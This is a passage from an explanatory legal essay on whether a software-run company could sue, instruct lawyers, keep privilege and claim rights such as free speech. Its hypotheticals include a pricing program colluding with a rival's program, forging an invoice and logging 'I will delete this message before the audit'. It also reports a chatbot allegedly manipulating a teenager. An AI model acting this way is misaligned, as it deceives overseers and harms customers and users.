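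In California small-claims courts, a company must normally send an officer, director or regular employee, and it cannot take someone on just for that purpose. The pump company could send a shop assistant but not its freelance bookkeeper. It also could not recover the whole $12,000 there, because California limits most small claims by companies to $6,250.

Some federal bodies also let a company appear without a lawyer. An authorised officer can represent a company in the Tax Court, which also admits certain accountants, according to a note in the U.S. Code. An officer can also handle many trademark matters for an American company at the Patent and Trademark Office. An algorithm-controlled company would need to appoint such an officer.

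English judges have more discretion. Under rule 39.6 of the Civil Procedure Rules, an employee can represent a company at trial if the company has authorised it and the court agrees. In *Irama PTE Limited v Formark Scaffolding Holdings Limited* (2026), the High Court traced the rule to a report by the senior judge Lord Woolf, who thought courts should normally agree. In *Arkeyo LLC v Metro Bank PLC*, a judge applied the same approach to hearings before trial.

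The employee need not have worked there for long. Legal Futures' *Man employed during hearing allowed to represent company* reports that Ian Andrews had represented a company for three years when Mrs Justice Eady noticed that he was not its employee. The company hired him while the hearing was adjourned, and she decided that the contract was not a sham and let him continue.

The Court of Appeal held in *Sunrule Ltd v Avinue Ltd* (2003) that a company can use a lay representative as of right in an English small claim, whether or not the representative works for it. Under these exceptions, a company does not need a lawyer, but a human must still appear for it.

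### Why the software cannot be the lawyer

To become a lawyer, an applicant usually has to earn a law degree, pass an exam and a character check, and swear an oath. States generally make it an offence to practise law without a licence. Legislatures could change these restrictions. Kalish (2026) notes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that Indiana's 1851 constitution let every voter practise law. Illinois was already stricter, and in 1917 it also banned corporations from providing legal services to customers. A company therefore cannot avoid the need for a human lawyer by becoming its own law firm.

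Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 also requires a lawyer to sign every paper that a represented party files. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that the claims have a basis in law and fact and that the purpose is not harassment. A court can fine a lawyer who signs carelessly, and must strike an unsigned paper unless a lawyer promptly signs it.

Software can draft court papers, provided the lawyer checks them. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work. Unchecked work can draw criticism from the court. Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse* reports that a Florida federal judge described a medical marijuana company's motion as "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI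 hallucination at worst" and warned the company's in-house lawyer about misusing chatbots.

People who represent themselves have more freedom to use AI, but they may not let it speak for them. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, representing himself in a New York appeal, played a video in which an AI-generated man began his argument. A judge asked who the man was and stopped the video within seconds. Regulators have also acted against exaggerated advertising. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had called its chatbot a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that the chatbot performed like a human lawyer.

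*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, pending in a federal court in Illinois, may show whether a chatbot's developer can be liable for unauthorised practice. According to Kalish, the insurer Nippon alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim, asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her, and, after ChatGPT agreed, dismissed her lawyers and used it to write more than 60 filings. Nippon is suing under the older Illinois statute on unlicensed individuals, although the 1917 ban on corporations seems to fit better. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a tool that widens access to justice and denies that it can have the knowledge or intent needed for some of Nippon's other claims. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool.

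Even if OpenAI won, an algorithm-controlled company would still need a lawyer to adopt any draft its software wrote. Dela Torre could file what ChatGPT wrote because she was entitled to represent herself, a right the company does not have.

England has gone further by letting software do most of a law firm's work. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised its first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts in the small-claims court. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* explains that the system cannot propose case law and takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's standards.

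In 2026 Garfield won its first trial, for a freelancer named Tamires Camal Taquidir. Legal Cheek reported that she paid about £400 to recover £7,000. The software did most of the work, including the witness statements, but a human barrister, Dominic Li, presented the case. Li said the AI-drafted documents were "more than sufficient" for the trial. His assessment is useful but limited evidence, because this was one small debt claim and he was on the winning side.

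If a software-run company used a service like this, its own program could approve each step as the client. One program would then be approving another's work, and only the accountable solicitors and whoever spoke at the hearing would be in a position to notice a mistake.

### Who can instruct the lawyer?

Every state has adopted some form of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Rule 1.13, a company's lawyer represents the company "acting through its duly authorized constituents". The official commentary lists officers, directors, employees and shareholders as constituents, along with "persons" who hold equivalent positions in other organisations, so a program does not fit the definition.

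A founder can solve most of this problem by giving the bookkeeper power to bring suits, because the lawyer then has a real constituent to talk to, even if the bookkeeper only passes on the program's instructions. A cautious lawyer would want to see the operating agreement before accepting the bookkeeper's authority, and would also need someone to answer questions. The client normally decides whether to settle, so if the customer offered $9,000 of the $12,000, the lawyer would have to take the offer to the company and wait for a reply.

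If the company has no human officers or employees, a lawyer might treat the operating agreement as a standing instruction to follow the program's output. The same reasoning connects the software to the company in contract law, but it is less secure here because the commentary assumes that people hold those positions. A lawyer who sues without authority may have to pay the other side's costs, so many would probably refuse the work unless the company first appointed someone.

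Rule 1.13 also covers wrongdoing inside a company. A lawyer who knows that someone in a company is breaking the law, in a way likely to injure the company substantially, must normally report the matter to a higher authority, if necessary the highest one. In an ordinary company, that might mean going over a sales manager's head to the board. But if a lawyer who advises the pump company on pricing finds its program's messages to the rival, the highest authority may be the program that sent them.

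The rule refers to wrongdoing by an officer, employee or other "person", so it may not apply to the program if read literally. If it does apply and the program continues the wrongdoing, the Model Rules let the lawyer reveal a clear violation to outsiders if necessary to prevent substantial injury to the company. Not every state has adopted that permission. The duty to report also covers only matters related to the lawyer's work, so a lawyer who came across the same messages while collecting the $12,000 debt might have no duty under this rule to report them.

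Other duties apply whatever the company's structure. A lawyer must not knowingly help a client commit a crime or fraud, or offer evidence they know is false. If the program produced a fake invoice to support the $12,000 claim, a lawyer who knew it was fake could not use it, and would have to withdraw if the company insisted. A lawyer usually needs the court's permission to withdraw during a lawsuit. The company then has to find a replacement, who may never learn why the first lawyer left, because the duty of confidentiality continues.

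### Who controls the company's secrets?

What a company tells its lawyer to get legal advice is normally privileged, meaning that nobody can force either of them to reveal it. The company can give up this privilege, and the Supreme Court considered who can do that on its behalf in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985). The former lawyer of a bankrupt commodities broker had refused to answer a regulator's questions, and the broker's trustee in bankruptcy then waived the privilege. The Court held that the trustee had the power to do so. It explained that in a solvent company this power belongs to the current management, which must use it consistently with its duties to the company.

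A program may be the closest thing an algorithm-controlled company has to management, but it owes no legal duties. A court could accept the program's decisions about attorney-client privilege because the operating agreement makes them the company's, or it could hold that nobody has the power to waive the privilege. The second ruling would not expose the company's secrets, because a lawyer must normally claim the privilege for a client who has not waived it.

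That would change if the company went bankrupt. Suppose the overcharged pump customers won $540,000 and the company had only $200,000. A trustee would take control of the privilege and could let the customers' lawyers read everything the program had sent to the company's lawyer, and the program would have no right to object.

Messages from the program to the lawyer probably qualify for attorney-client privilege. The law treats the program as the company's tool, and an email does not lose protection just because software wrote it. The program's exchanges with another AI model are much less likely to be privileged. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's conversations with Claude about his defence were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. The company would also lose protection for advice it had sought in order to commit a crime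 or fraud, but that exception depends on the client's intent, so the other side would have to show what a company without people intended.

### How much of a check is it?

The rule is arguably a safeguard because it puts an identifiable person, with a career to lose, behind every lawsuit in the ordinary courts. That person can ask for evidence, refuse a dishonest claim and answer to the judge. The rule also makes lawsuits cost money. If each court challenge in Hoel and Aguirre's M-corp scenario needed $2,500 of a lawyer's time, a thousand would cost $2.5 million. That expense makes it harder for a software-run company to flood the courts than for a person with a chatbot. Dela Torre's alleged 60 filings cost her very little because, as an individual, she didn't need a lawyer to sign them.

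A lawyer's job is to serve the client, and the company can hire one. Most states have thousands of lawyers, and the company needs only one who is willing. The ethical rules don't forbid a lawyer from representing a client merely because software runs it, and the duty of confidentiality may stop the lawyer from revealing that it does. A lawyer who thinks a lawsuit is lawful but unwise can advise against it, but normally has to accept the client's decision or withdraw.

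Debt collection shows how little a lawyer's signature can mean in practice. In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm that had filed more than 350,000 collection suits in about four years. The Bureau alleged that automated systems and non-lawyers prepared the suits and that lawyers spent hardly any time on them. The firm settled in 2015 for $3.1 million. Human creditors and human lawyers did this with much older software, and a federal agency had to stop them.

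The rule therefore seems more useful against a false claim than against a company controlled by software. A conscientious lawyer would probably catch the fake invoice, but has no reason to investigate who runs a client suing over a genuine unpaid bill. A legislature could require any company that sues to name, in its first filing, the human being who authorised the lawsuit.

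## Which constitutional protections do companies have, and would they survive without humans?

A company with a lawyer can sue the government as well as its customers. If a county takes the pump company's warehouse for a new road and refuses to pay, the company can sue for what the building was worth. The U.S. Constitution never mentions companies, so judges have had to decide clause by clause which of its protections a company can claim. The companies in those cases had people in them, and the judges often cited those people as the reason for their decisions.

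### Creature of the state, stand-in for people, or actor in its own right

Judges rarely choose between the three theories of what a company is, but they have drawn on all of them. One theory is that the state creates a company and can therefore decide which rights it gets. Under this theory, who is inside the company doesn't matter. Judges have mostly used it to refuse rights.

Another idea is that a company stands in for its members. In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation was an "invisible, intangible, and artificial being" and not a citizen, but he let the Bank sue in federal court because its members were citizens. In *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights*, Blair and Pollman (2015) trace this reasoning through two centuries of cases and conclude that the Supreme Court has never given a company a constitutional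 right for its own sake. They call some of a company's rights "derivative", because those rights protect the people it represents, and others "instrumental", because they protect outsiders.

The third idea, that a company is a real actor with its own identity, would help an algorithm-controlled company most, but the Court has hardly used it. It came close in an 1844 case, when it treated a railroad as an artificial person belonging to its home state and ignored the shareholders. Ten years later it relied on the shareholders again, presuming that they were all citizens of that state. Blair and Pollman think the stand-in idea fitted large companies badly by about 1910, when these companies had thousands of passive investors, professional managers and brand names that belonged to no particular person.

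Meir Dan-Cohen's story of the Personless Corporation tests the three ideas. In the version retold in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021), the corporation buys back all its own shares, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal status would barely change, and that it could still enforce contracts and give money to charities. He seems right about contracts, but it is much less certain that the corporation would keep its constitutional rights if those rights come from people.

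### Hobby Lobby

In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, the Supreme Court gave its plainest statement of the idea that a company's rights stand in for those of the people behind it. The case concerned a statute rather than the Constitution. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act bars the federal government from substantially burdening "a person's exercise of religion" unless it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to pursue it. Hobby Lobby, a chain of 500 craft shops with more than 13,000 employees, belonged to the Greens, a Christian family. Federal rules required its health plan to cover contraceptives, and the Greens objected on religious grounds to four of the 20 approved methods. Excluding those four could have cost their businesses about $475 million a year.

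The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) ruled for the company by five votes to four. A general federal statute on definitions includes corporations in the word "person" unless the context indicates otherwise, and the majority found nothing in the Act that did. The majority said the purpose of this legal fiction "is to provide protection for human beings". By its reasoning, limits on searches protect the privacy of employees and others connected with the company, compensation for seized property protects everyone with a financial stake in the company, and religious freedom protects the people who own and control it.

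A lower court had objected that companies do not pray or worship apart from the people in them. The majority agreed but thought this was beside the point, because companies without their people "cannot do anything at all".

An algorithm-controlled company can do a good deal without owners or officers, so lawyers on both sides could quote this opinion. The company's lawyer would cite the text and the majority's remark that no known meaning of "person" covers some corporations but not others, while the government's lawyer would cite the purpose.

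On religion, the government has a much stronger argument than the company. Hobby Lobby closes on Sundays, although its owners, the Greens, estimate that this costs them millions in sales. A founder could program an LLC to close on Sundays too, and then leave. But a law that later forced the LLC to open would not burden the conscience of any owner or manager. An employee who objected to Sunday work would have their own claim and wouldn't need the company's.

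### How courts decide what counts as a person

Judges have often had to decide whether an unfamiliar kind of organisation is a legal person. The legal scholar Nadia Banteka collected 53 American decisions on this, the earliest from 1809. Ten came from the Supreme Court, 22 from lower federal courts and 21 from state courts. Banteka searched for phrases such as "legal person" and "juridical entities" until no new cases appeared, then read each opinion, labelled and counted the grounds the judges had relied on, and found 32 different ones.

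When courts decided whether an entity was a person, the reason they gave most often was that a statute made it one, which they cited in 47% of cases. In 40% they cited the entity's power to sue and be sued, and in 15% they cited a statute that implied personhood without stating it. Some judges, including a quarter of those in the lower state courts, asked whether the entity was made up of individuals. The entity's autonomy, which scholars of AI personhood discuss constantly, came up in only 2% of cases.

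Banteka concludes that the courts have no consistent test and that their decisions do not support personhood for AI systems. Some of the courts' reasoning is also circular. Judges infer that an entity is a person from its power to sue, but an entity normally has that power because it is a person.

The same figures are encouraging for an algorithm-controlled company. Statute makes an LLC a separate entity and lets it sue, so it meets the two most common conditions no matter who or what runs it. But how often judges mention a ground does not show how much it mattered to them, and being a legal person does not settle which rights a company has. *The Corporate Baby in the Bathwater* argues that the law can coherently recognise companies as persons with some rights but not all.

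### The protections that companies have

| Protection | Leading case | Reason | Whom it could serve if the company has no people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal protection of the laws | *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) | The Court gave none; a judge below reasoned that people keep their rights when they form a company | Creditors, a little |
| Due process before losing property | *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889) | The Court treated *Santa Clara* as having settled the point | Creditors and trading partners |
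| No unreasonable searches | *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) | A company is an association of individuals | People whose information it holds |
| Compensation for taken property | *Monongahela Navigation v. United States* (1893) | The public should not load its costs onto one owner | Creditors and trading partners |

Companies have other protections too, including the rule against trying a defendant twice for the same crime. The next section deals with speech.

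*Santa Clara* is a strange foundation for so much law because the statement that companies count as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment appears only in the court reporter's introductory note, which Harkins calls an "Erroneous Headnote that Became Law". California let most taxpayers deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property but did not let railroads do so. The railroads refused to pay, arguing that this was unequal treatment, and the Supreme Court ruled for them on a narrower point about how the state had taxed their fences. Atkinson (2022) attributes the results in both *Santa Clara* and *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, a foundation of civil rights law from the same year, to the broad reading of equal protection that corporate lawyers had been promoting.

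The reasoning came from Justice Stephen Field, who had heard the case in the lower court. He wrote that people who form a company "do not, because of such association, lose their rights to protection". That reasoning does not apply if no people have associated. Losing equal protection might not matter much, because courts usually uphold an economic rule if lawmakers could have had any rational basis for it. A special tax on companies without human managers would probably be upheld even if those companies could claim equal protection.

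Property protection is more likely to survive without humans in the company. Suppose the pump company has no members, owns a warehouse worth $350,000 and owes its suppliers $120,000. If the county could take the building without compensation, the suppliers might never get their money. A bank with a mortgage on the warehouse would have its own claim, because a mortgage is property, but an ordinary supplier has no property right in the building and depends on the company's. Due process also helps the suppliers through the company, which can demand notice and a hearing before it loses the building.

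The remaining $230,000 is harder to justify, because no living person has a claim to it. The best precedent for the company is *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), in which New Hampshire tried to take control of a private college by rewriting its charter. The donors no longer had any interest in what they had given, but the Court protected the college anyway, reasoning that the corporation "stands in their place" and would use the gifts as they had wished. A founder who has left arguably resembles those donors. But the college had trustees to defend it and students to teach, and a founder's wish that a pump business should run forever seems a much weaker reason to protect property. The simpler argument, from *Monongahela*, is that the public got a road and should not get it at one owner's expense, regardless of who or what the owner is.

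Blair and Pollman propose a stricter test for derivative rights. The Court should be able to identify the people a right comes from, and those people must have joined together for a purpose connected with it. Bayern's 1,000 scattered members are identifiable, but they joined for the money. Under this test they could perhaps support a claim about property, but not one about religion or privacy. A company with no members, officers or staff could have only instrumental rights, which Blair and Pollman consider weaker and more open to regulation.

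CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Constitutional Standing of Corporations* (2013) suggests asking whether an organisation can litigate a constitutional right effectively. A software-run company with a good lawyer could argue about the value of a warehouse as well as anyone, but it would struggle to prove a sincere religious belief.

To protect the humans who deal with companies that are almost fully autonomous, Reyes has suggested a "limited personhood" under which such a company could be sued and could buy insurance, but might have no other rights. Taken literally, this would let the county take the warehouse without paying for it and leave the suppliers unpaid. Even a rule meant only to protect outsiders would therefore need to keep some protection for the company's property.

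### The protections that companies lack

Article IV of the Constitution entitles the citizens of each state to the "privileges and immunities" of citizens in the others, but the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) that a company is not a citizen under this clause. The case concerned an agent for New York insurance companies who had sold policies in Virginia without the licence it required for out-of-state insurers. The Court followed *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), in which Chief Justice Roger Taney reasoned that members who wanted a citizen's privileges for their company's contracts would also have to accept a citizen's personal liability for them. A company with no members has an even weaker claim, because it has no citizens whose privileges it could claim and nobody to accept the liability. Other parts of the Constitution, especially those on interstate commerce, now limit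 how far states can shut out each other's companies.

Companies also lack "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) began when a group of AT&T's competitors requested documents the company had given a federal agency during an investigation. The Act exempts law-enforcement records whose release would unjustifiably invade personal privacy. AT&T argued that if "person" includes corporations, "personal" must include them too. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, noting that adjectives often differ in meaning from their related nouns, as "corny" does from "corn". The decision rests on ordinary English, so it would also apply to a company with no people. Such a company could still use the Act's separate exemption for trade secrets.

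The most important protection companies lack is the Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate oneself. A leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988). A grand jury, which investigates possible crimes, ordered Randy Braswell to hand over the records of two companies he ran. His wife and mother were directors but had no authority over the business. Braswell argued that handing over the records would incriminate him personally. The Court ruled against him, five to four. He held the records as the companies' representative, so handing them over was legally the companies' act, and companies have no Fifth Amendment right to refuse.

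Since 1906, the Supreme Court has given several reasons for denying companies the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. The state that creates a company keeps the power to inspect it. The right protects natural persons and their private papers. Most evidence of a company's wrongdoing is in its own records, so a right to withhold them would make many laws unenforceable. All three reasons apply to a company without people, and the last is stronger there because there may be no human witness to question instead.

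Maclin's *Long Overdue* (2021) points out that the Court has stated this rule many times "but never directly" held it, and argues that people who work for companies should keep their own right to silence. An algorithm-controlled company might try to argue from the lack of a direct holding, but it would very probably lose because the Court has stated the rule consistently for more than a century.

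### An investigator asks for the logs and the weights

Suppose a federal grand jury suspects that the pump company's program agreed with a rival's program to charge $790. The jury issues a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, for the model's weights and every log the program has written in six years.

The company can object that a subpoena demands too much. The precedent is *Hale v. Henkel*, in which a grand jury investigating the tobacco trade had demanded a company's agreements and correspondence with a long list of other firms, dating back to the company's founding. The U.S. Supreme Court called the subpoena "far too sweeping" and doubted that the business could have carried on without so many of its papers. The Court still upheld the contempt order against Edwin Hale, the officer who had refused to cooperate, because he had also refused to answer questions.

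The opinion described companies in two ways within three pages. A company is a "creature of the State", so it cannot withhold its books merely because they are incriminating. It is also "an association of individuals", so it keeps its protection against unreasonable searches. Justice John Marshall Harlan would have denied companies that second protection because, he argued, they are not part of "the people" whom the Fourth Amendment mentions. His view lost, but a court could use it to deny the protection to a company with no people in it.

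Courts are now less sympathetic to companies that object to the size of a demand. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a company challenging a grand jury subpoena as irrelevant must show there is no reasonable possibility that the material will be useful. The pump company might persuade a judge to leave out six years of delivery logs, but not the pricing logs and messages from the months around the price rise.

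The weights are relevant too, because an engineer would need them to rerun the program with the channel to the rival blocked. The company can argue that they are a trade secret, but a judge would probably still require it to produce them and restrict who could see them, perhaps to one expert on a secure computer. If the company rents its model, it has no weights to produce, and the grand jury would have to ask the developer for them.

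If investigators came to take the server instead, they would normally need a warrant. In *G.M. Leasing v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that tax agents had violated the Fourth Amendment by entering a company's office without a warrant and taking its records. In *Hobby Lobby*, the Court explained that this protection serves the privacy of people connected with the company. That reasoning covers a server that holds customers' messages and a shop assistant's sick notes, but it is hard to apply to one that holds only price calculations. Requiring a warrant would still make practical sense, because officers outside a locked office usually can't know whose information is inside.

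A company cannot withhold its logs on the ground that they are incriminating. Suppose one entry reads "I will delete this message before the audit." If a human sole trader had written that on paper, the words would have no protection, because nobody forced the trader to write them. But the trader might be able to refuse to hand over the paper, because by doing so the trader would be admitting that it existed, that the trader had it and that it was genuine. The Supreme Court recognised that argument for a sole trader in 1984, but a company cannot use it, even if it has only one owner.

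Under *Braswell*, the company's bookkeeper would also have to hand over any logs they held, even if the logs showed that they had helped to arrange the scheme. In return, prosecutors could not tell a jury that the bookkeeper delivered them. The Court left open what happens when a company has a single employee, because the jury would guess who had produced the records. An algorithm-controlled company might well have only one employee. The software could avoid the problem by sending the files itself, which would leave no human act to protect.

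A company with no employees still has to obey. The Court quoted with approval a lower court's statement that a company "must find some means by which to comply", usually by appointing someone to do it. A judge could fine the company for every day it failed to produce the logs, or issue a warrant for the server.

Investigators could also question the bookkeeper, who could refuse to give any answer that might be personally incriminating. The program has no such right, so once investigators had the weights, they could run a copy and ask it about the price rise as often as they liked, though its answers might not be reliable. Even the four dissenters in *Braswell*, who wanted to protect the man holding the records, described the right to silence as belonging to a natural person and guarding "the realm of human thought and expression".

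## Would it have freedom of speech, including political spending?

Companies have freedom of speech, although they have no right to silence. The First Amendment forbids any law "abridging the freedom of speech" and does not specify whose speech. An American company can advertise its products, lobby legislators and spend as much as it likes on election advertisements, provided it does not coordinate them with a candidate. In Reyes's retelling of Dan-Cohen's story, the Personless Corporation supports political candidates who favour its business, and continues to do so after computers have replaced everyone who worked there.

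LoPucki's list of rights also includes free speech and campaign spending. Whether courts would agree depends on why companies have these rights. The Supreme Court has given two main reasons, and only one applies to a company without people.

### The rights of listeners and the rights of members

In 1976 Massachusetts voters voted on whether the state could tax higher personal incomes at higher rates. Two banks and three other companies, including Gillette, wanted to pay for publicity against the proposal. State law made that a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $50,000 for the company and up to a year in prison for an officer who authorised it.

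The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). The state's highest court had asked how far corporations have First Amendment rights, which the majority called "the wrong question". The majority asked instead whether the law restricted the kind of speech the Amendment protects, reasoning that the value of speech in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source".

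That argument could protect a company with no humans. A voter who reads that a tax will add $40 to the price of a pump learns the same thing whether a sales manager or a program wrote the leaflet. One dissenter suggested that ideas deserve less protection if they are not the product of "individual choice". The majority answered that this would also reduce protection for newspaper editorials and everything else a corporate body publishes. Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court used the same reasoning to let a New York utility include leaflets on controversial public issues with customers' bills.

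*Bellotti* still did not rule on speech by software. The sources of speech it listed were corporations, associations, unions and individuals, all of which were or included people. The majority also left open whether a restriction that is invalid for individuals might sometimes be valid for corporations.

The second argument is prominent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to show a film attacking Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from spending their own money on broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election, or on urging people to vote for or against one. The Court struck down the ban, again by five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy repeated the argument about listeners and also wrote that Congress cannot punish "citizens, or associations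 of citizens, for simply engaging in political speech". On this view, people keep their freedom of speech when they form a company, but a company with no members, officers or staff is not an association of citizens.

The Court did not say which argument would prevail if they conflicted, because both supported the same result in the case before it. Justice Antonin Scalia made both arguments in his concurrence, observing that the Amendment's text refers to speech and not to speakers, and arguing that an individual's right to speak includes speaking together with others.

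The second argument may apply poorly even to a company with members. The government had said that the ban protected shareholders who disagreed with a company's politics, and Kennedy replied that they could object through "the procedures of corporate democracy". In Bayern's LLC with 1,000 scattered members, those procedures cannot change anything. The members are formally an association of citizens, but the company's political views are not meaningfully theirs.

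*Citizens United and the Paradox of "Corporate Speech"* criticises the Court for turning people's freedom of association into a freedom of the association itself, while barely discussing what "speech" is. If that reading of the decision is right, the decision helps an algorithm-controlled company, because an association with rights of its own might keep them after its last member leaves.

### Justice Barrett's question about AI tools

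In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social-media platforms could remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but explained that a platform exercises protected editorial judgement when it compiles a feed by its own standards. The privacy group EPIC, in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online*, interprets this protection as covering only moderation based on a platform's community guidelines.

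Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, thought the First Amendment protects a decision by people at a platform to remove posts that support a certain candidate. In her view, it does so even if they write an algorithm that finds the posts and does most of the deleting alone, because the algorithm carries out a choice that people made. But she asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool," ask it only to remove hateful posts, and the tool decides what counts as hateful.

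Barrett left the question unanswered, and no other justice joined her concurrence. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) treats the issue as a possible exception to a general rule that platforms have the same power over their feeds as newspapers have over their pages. The concurrence raises two problems for an algorithm-controlled company: software makes its expressive choices, and it may not be "composed of human beings with First Amendment rights", which is why Barrett wrote that corporations have those rights.

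### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's words are speech came from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbots had manipulated her son and that the company was trying to use the First Amendment to protect itself.

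When Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the lawsuit, it relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words and did not claim a right of its own to speak. Conway agreed that it could assert its users' rights. According to the order attached to Garcia's testimony, a business can often assert the rights of its customers, as a beer seller once did when Oklahoma barred young men from buying weak beer. If a court decided that an algorithm-controlled company had no free speech rights of its own, the company might still be able to assert those of its audience.

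But Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She drew on Barrett's concurrence and found that the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She also noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights. Most of the claims went ahead, including product-liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages.

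Law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway was plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. He thinks a court could reasonably ask who the speaker is, but not whether there is any speech. He also calls the remark about chatbots a straw man, because nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot, and its developer has the same First Amendment rights as any other company. That reply works for Character Technologies, which has founders and staff, but it would settle much less for a company that had only a program.

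In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so Conway never had to return to the question and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling does not bind other judges, and in it Conway only declined to decide the question early, so it is weak support for the claim that machine-made text is never speech.

Two other rulings from 2025 dealt with algorithms or AI and speech, though neither involved a company controlled by software. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court refused to treat every personalised social-media feed as protected expression, because whether a feed is protected depends on how its algorithm works. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive AI-altered election content. Christopher Kohls had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody, so the speaker was clearly human and the AI was his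 tool.

### Does speech need a human speaker?

Toni Massaro and Helen Norton began much of the academic debate with their 2016 article *Siri-ously?*. They found no firm barrier in free-speech law to protecting speech that future AI systems could produce without human direction. They argued that much of that law is about listeners' interests and distrust of government censorship, neither of which depends on the speaker being human. In a 2017 sequel with Margot Kaminski, they added that listeners' interests can also justify regulation, for example when software deceives people or hides that it is software.

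In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' First Amendment rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign publishers had any. If Americans have a right to read a pamphlet from a source without First Amendment rights, it is not obvious why it should matter that the source is a program.

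Critics answer that a human still wrote the pamphlet. Peter Salib, one of the three scholars who proposed the A-corp, has argued that when a generative AI system produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Its developers do not choose the words and usually cannot predict them. Salib accepts that listeners have some interest in the text, but thinks courts protecting that interest should review restrictions less strictly than they would for a person's speech.

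The lawyers in Florida similarly disagreed about whether speech requires intent. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* explains that Garcia relied on a flag-burning case in which the Supreme Court considered whether the protester had intended to convey a particular message. She argued that language models have no intentions. Character Technologies replied that intent matters only for conduct such as flag-burning, and that its chatbots produced "pure speech". TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief supporting Garcia that chatbots generate text statistically, without human intent or expressive purpose.

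On the other side, AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls Conway's ruling unfortunate. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech group, objects that the ruling ignored "the full array of rights-holders". Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had already identified some of these rights-holders in 2023, including the developers who shape a model's answers and the users who ask it to help them write something of their own.

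In an algorithm-controlled company, only the listeners remain of these supposed rights-holders. Nobody at the company asks for the text, the founder has left, and the developer of a rented model has no particular view on what the company says. Such a company is therefore a much cleaner test of the listener argument than a chatbot is, and a court could accept the argument for chatbots without accepting it here.

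The critics are persuasive about the company's own rights, since a company that expresses nobody's views has no self-expression to protect, but less so about what the government may do. If officials could suppress any text without a human author, they could ban an accurate software-written report on lead in a city's water because it embarrassed the mayor, and residents would lose the access to information that *Bellotti* was meant to protect.

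### Advertising, lobbying, elections and donations

Courts and Congress treat different kinds of persuasion differently, so a company without people could have strong protection for one and none for another.

| Activity | General rule for companies | Main difficulty without humans |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising products | Protected if truthful, though less than political speech | Very little |
| Lobbying | Protected, with registration duties | Registration rules look for human lobbyists |
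| Independent election spending | Protected, with disclosure | Reports ask who controls the company |
| Donations to federal candidates | Forbidden to corporations | An LLC may have no member to count as the donor |

**Advertising** is the easiest case because, as *Bellotti* explains, the First Amendment protects it mainly for the benefit buyers get from the "free flow of commercial information". If the pump company truthfully advertises a pump for $700, customers benefit whether a person or an algorithm set the price. A state can ban misleading advertisements outright, and it can restrict truthful ones if it has a substantial reason and the restriction is no broader than necessary. It can also require factual statements that are reasonably related to preventing deception, so a rule requiring the company to tell customers they are dealing with software would have a good chance of surviving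 a First Amendment challenge.

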